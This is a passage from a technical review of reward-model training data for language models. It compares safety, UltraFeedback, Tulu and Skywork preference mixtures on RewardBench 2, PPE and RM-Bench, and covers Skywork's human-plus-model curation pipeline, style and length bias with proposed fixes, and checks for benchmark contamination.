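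Liu and colleagues trained reward models on two versions of another public mixture, one with safety data and one without. The model trained with safety data scores 5.7 points higher on RewardBench and 9.1 points higher on RM-Bench, which both include safety questions, but 2.1 points lower on JudgeBench, which has none.

Training a reward model on safety data alone works badly. A model trained only on HH-RLHF's harmlessness and red-teaming comparisons scored 31.3 on RewardBench 2, the lowest of the 39 scores, and matched only 41.9% of the human votes in PPE, which is below chance. Although it is a modern decoder, it did about as badly on RewardBench 2 as OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, which scored 32.0.

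### UltraFeedback in a decoder and an encoder

UltraFeedback's preferences evidently can transfer well to RewardBench 2, since a decoder that Liu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone scored 64.7. EvalForge, however, says that its DeBERTa scored 25.3 because it learned UltraFeedback-style preferences and that these don't transfer.

The two reward models still differ in size, pretraining, instruction tuning, attention direction and input limit, and the two versions of UltraFeedback may not contain the same pairs. But the prompts, answers and labeller in both versions come from the same source, so the choice of dataset probably explains little of the 39-point gap.

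The decoder's score also casts doubt on one explanation for DeBERTa's 15.8% on Focus, which is that UltraFeedback taught it to favour longer answers. Liu and colleagues don't break the decoder's score down by domain. But if it had also scored 15.8 on Focus, its other five domains would have to average

$$\frac{6 \times 64.7 - 15.8}{5} \approx 74.5.$$

That is very unlikely, because one of the five is precise instruction following, where every earlier reward model scored below 50. If training on UltraFeedback does produce a preference for length, the decoder must have learned it less strongly or relied more on the prompt.

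This argument doesn't apply to OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, which was trained on a mixture that includes HH-RLHF but not UltraFeedback. Nobody has published a RewardBench 2 score for a modern decoder trained on that mixture. The poor result from HH-RLHF's harmlessness data suggests the mixture may explain part of DeBERTa's low score.

### Combining two mixtures

Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, varying the base model, preference data and training settings. The table shows their best RewardBench 2 score for each combination.

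| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after supervised tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B after supervised tuning | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

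Using both mixtures gives the highest score for every base model tested with more than one option. The next table shows the five smaller models' average results in each domain.

| Domain | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.8 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 36.1 | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| Math | 63.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Safety | 81.9 | 88.7 | 86.3 |
| Focus | 73.7 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
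| Ties | 57.6 | 59.9 | 70.3 |

Skywork's data gives much better results than Tulu's on Focus and Safety, but much worse results on Factuality. Combining the two gives better results overall. Adding the Tulu data to Skywork's raises Factuality by 12.9 points and Ties by 10.4, but lowers Focus for all five models and Safety for four of them. In Math, the averages for Skywork, Tulu and the combination are almost identical, although individual base models vary.

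Skywork's mixture has less than a third as many pairs as Tulu's, yet all five smaller models score higher overall when trained on it. But Malik and colleagues found that training on only a sample of either mixture lowered the score, so the number of pairs still matters within each one.

They also questioned the usual practice of training for a single epoch (one pass through the data) to avoid overfitting. They tried one, two and three epochs, and 8 of the 18 models in the first table were trained for two. A second epoch is therefore worth trying, but the results don't show that it usually helps. The researchers chose the best run by its benchmark score, and a second epoch that made no real difference would still score higher about half the time. Some of the reward models that did well in PPO were trained for more than one epoch, so the extra training doesn't necessarily make a reward model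 less useful.

### How Skywork selected 26 million pairs

Liu and colleagues selected 26 million of 40 million public preference pairs in two stages. Only the first stage involved people, and it started from the revised version of Skywork's 80,000-pair mixture.

Language models first annotate each pair with the type of task, whether the preference is objective, how controversial it is, what the user probably wants and how to judge the answers. People then check some of the pairs. They must use a search engine to check factual claims and a language model to run any code, but they make the final decision.

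The researchers train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and test it on the pairs that people have checked. For each of these test pairs, they then retrieve $k$ similar pairs from the unchecked pool:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the response the human chose. A pair that the model ranks incorrectly brings in eight new pairs, while a correctly ranked pair brings in four if $p = 0.6$ and one if $p = 0.95$. Language models label the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. Concentrating on the reward model's mistakes should improve connectivity, although the researchers don't measure it. Eight rounds produce about a million pairs.

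In the second stage, the best reward model so far checks the tens of millions of remaining pairs. It keeps a pair if its preference matches the existing label; otherwise, language models judge the pair. Another filter uses a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs, and keeps a pair if this model and at least one other judge agree with its label.

Filtering with a reward model could reinforce that model's mistakes, so Liu and colleagues asked people to review a sample of its decisions. The reviewers agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. When an older Skywork model did the filtering, the figures were 69% and 57%.

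Human annotators worked for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than 0.5% of the final 26 million pairs.

### Human and language-model labels

Liu and colleagues tested parts of this process in only the first of its eight rounds because repeating them all would have taken too long. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points over the starting model, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar examples with human labels added 0.9 points compared with using language-model labels alone.

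But the human labels helped much less without the supporting process. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. When annotators also had the language models' notes, the score reached 72.1, and with the full set of rules and tools it reached 74.2. Each condition used different pairs, and scores from the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels could be noise. Most of the benefit seems to come from clear criteria and fact-checking.

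The researchers also relabelled the human-checked pairs in several ways and compared the results with the original labels.

| Labelling method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar examples retrieved | 93% | 84% |

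Since the original labels came from people who used language-model tools, this comparison favours methods that also combine the two.

### Separating amount from quality

The clearest test used an early 16-million-pair version of the collection. Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs and saw no improvement over the starting model. When they curated the pairs first, the score kept rising as they added more. Reversing the labels of the pairs that curation had rejected and putting them back into the training data raised the score further, which suggests that many of the public labels were wrong.

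Combining all the public datasets didn't help either. Together they averaged 68.9 across the seven benchmark scores, while the best single dataset, a mixture from the OLMo 2 project, averaged 69.4. A half-point difference between single runs means little, but adding dozens of other datasets didn't raise the average much. Malik and colleagues did improve their results by combining data, but they used two mixtures that developers had already selected and that had different strengths.

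Training on more Chatbot Arena votes improved a reward model's predictions of other Arena votes, but not its accuracy outside the training distribution. A model trained on 100,000 votes matched 69.4% of the Arena votes in PPE, compared with 67.1% for one trained on 55,000. On RewardBench 2, the model trained on 100,000 votes scored lower (52.2 against 54.3).

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model was trained on more than 2.4 million pairs. The model scores 53.4 on RewardBench 2, lower than the 56.8 that Liu and colleagues got by training on HelpSteer2's 10,000 pairs. This comparison is weaker evidence because the base models probably differ.

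Large amounts of curated data help. Skywork trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct once on its 80,000-pair mixture and once on its 26 million pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss both times. The average of seven benchmark scores rose from 69.1 to 85.8. The quality and content of the data changed along with the amount, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. In an early training run, an 8-billion-parameter model overtook the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model after only 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the total. The first few hundred thousand good pairs seem to bring much of the benefit, although the score kept improving after that.

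Some of this improvement may come from the data's similarity to the benchmarks. The human annotators prioritized pairs with objective, uncontroversial answers, and about three quarters of the collection is objective. Many benchmark questions also have objectively correct answers, so this selection probably reduces distribution shift as well as removing wrong labels.

Changing the loss has helped less than changing the data. Several groups modified the loss for reward models built on Gemma 2 27B, mostly using Skywork's first mixture or similar data. Skywork's model, which uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, still has the highest average score in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

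### Preferences for length and style

A reward model can learn that longer, better formatted or more polite answers usually win, whether or not they are correct. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports RM-Bench results for six reward models with 8 billion parameters each. All six score between 73.3% and 75.8% on normal comparisons, where both answers have the same style, but between 33.9% and 53.7% on hard ones, where the wrong answer has the richer style.

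The normal model used earlier gives a rough way to separate the effects of content and style. Suppose the correct answer leads by an average of $c$ when the styles match, measured in standard deviations of the margin. A richer style adds $s$ to that lead in easy comparisons, where the correct answer has it, and subtracts $s$ in hard ones. Then

$$c = \Phi^{-1}(\text{normal}), \qquad s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(\text{easy}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{hard})\right].$$

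The table applies these formulas to results from Sun and colleagues (first four rows) and Liu and colleagues (last three).

| Base model | Preference data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Content, $c$ | Style, $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 90.7 | 75.8 | 43.8 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | Tulu and Skywork | 85.5 | 73.3 | 51.0 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
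| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork, 80,000 pairs | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | Includes OffsetBias | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Skywork, 26 million pairs | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork, 26 million pairs | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.64 | 0.39 |

In the Tulu model, style has a larger effect than content. The preference data isn't the only cause of such biases, since the models in the second and third rows were trained on the same mixture, and the one built on the instruction-tuned base model has the stronger style preference.

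With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, moving from Skywork's first mixture to its second reduces the effect of style by about 40% and more than doubles the effect of content. The higher hard score therefore reflects better judgment of content as well as less style bias. Liu and colleagues noticed in early experiments that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting, but they published no figures for this.

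The model whose training data includes OffsetBias has a relatively small style preference and judges content about as well as most of the others. OffsetBias is much less useful by itself. A reward model trained only on it averages 57.9 across the seven benchmark scores and matches 51.3% of PPE's human votes, which is close to chance.

Sun and colleagues reduced the bias without new preference data or retraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal vectors into many features, to compare 500 Markdown answers with plain-text copies. They then switched off the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Across the six models, average accuracy rose 7.3 points on hard comparisons but fell 5.1 on easy ones and 1.0 on normal ones. Overall accuracy rose by only about half a point, so the change made the models fairer to plain answers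 but barely better at recognizing correct ones.

Politeness can have a similar effect. In a controlled test, adding a few polite phrases to the rejected answers lowered the older Skywork Llama model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Switching off the features associated with those phrases raised accuracy to 66.0%.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, instead encourage the reward model to pay attention to the prompt. They train a small network to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer. The reconstruction error, $s$, should be low when the answer addresses the prompt. They then train the reward model with the loss

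$$L = -\log\sigma\big((r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + k\,(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the effect. If the chosen answer fits the prompt better, the second difference is negative, so the reward model needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. Refusals can look off-topic even when they are correct, so the method ignores the second term when the chosen answer's error is much higher than the rejected one's.

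The method raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8% for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on 70,000 pairs. Ranking answers by reconstruction error alone puts an original answer above a version with added stylistic flourishes 87.7% of the time, but it distinguishes chosen from rejected answers only about half the time. Reconstruction error can therefore supplement the preference labels but not replace them. The method might help an encoder with Focus, where every wrong answer responds to a different prompt, but Lu and colleagues tested it only on decoders.

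### Overlap with the benchmarks

Skywork revised its first data mixture because some of the prompts overlapped with RewardBench. After it removed the overlapping pairs, scores on that benchmark rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the Llama 3.1 8B model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the Gemma 2 27B model. There is no sign that the overlap had inflated the original scores, although it was a good reason to doubt them.

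RM-Bench shares many prompts with RewardBench, so the revision could have affected RM-Bench scores too. The Gemma model's score fell by 0.9 points and the Llama model's by 7.1. The Llama result is hard to interpret because the revised model scored lower on easy comparisons (70.5%) than on normal ones (74.2%), the reverse of the usual pattern.

For the second mixture, Liu and colleagues removed any pair that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark prompt. This filter can't detect prompts shorter than that, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow, so they later searched both prompts and answers for shared runs as short as five tokens. A language model reviewed the matches and found no real contamination. Neither search would reliably catch a paraphrase or a translation.

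Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model matches 77.3% of the human votes in PPE, compared with 68.6% for the best entry in the benchmark's original results and 69.4% for the reward model trained on 100,000 votes from the same website. The result isn't specific to Llama, since a Gemma 2 9B model trained on Skywork's 26 million pairs matches 76.9%. It still deserves an independent check, because training on the curated data may make models better at predicting people's votes, or some of the test material may have entered the training data in a form that the filters missed.

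Preference data can also suit a benchmark without containing any of its questions, which may be one reason Malik and colleagues saw signs of tuning to RewardBench. Scores on the benchmark's two versions correlated less closely for other developers' models than for the models Malik and colleagues trained.

### Encoders and curated data

No published study appears to have trained an encoder on millions of curated preference pairs. Pan came closest with TinyRM. Its three specialist models were trained on a total of about 77,000 Skywork pairs, nearly all of Skywork's first mixture. The single 400-million-parameter model, trained on these pairs and about 202,000 from older datasets, scored 75.6 on RewardBench. Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B model, trained only on the revised mixture, scored 93.1.

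The older pairs may have lowered the encoder's accuracy, since they outnumbered the curated ones by more than two to one. But the two models also differ in size, pretraining and scoring format, and Pan calculated the average differently. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* trained PrefBERT, the other recent encoder, on two sets of rated answers instead. These sets, Prometheus-preference and MOCHA, were chosen to cover both long and short responses.

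A more direct test, already possible with public data, would be to train ModernBERT on the combined Tulu and Skywork mixtures and compare it with the decoders that Malik and colleagues trained on the same data. The lowest-scoring of these decoders, built on Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, reached 64.9 on RewardBench 2. Training a decoder of ModernBERT's size on the same pairs would show how much of any remaining gap comes from the number of parameters.
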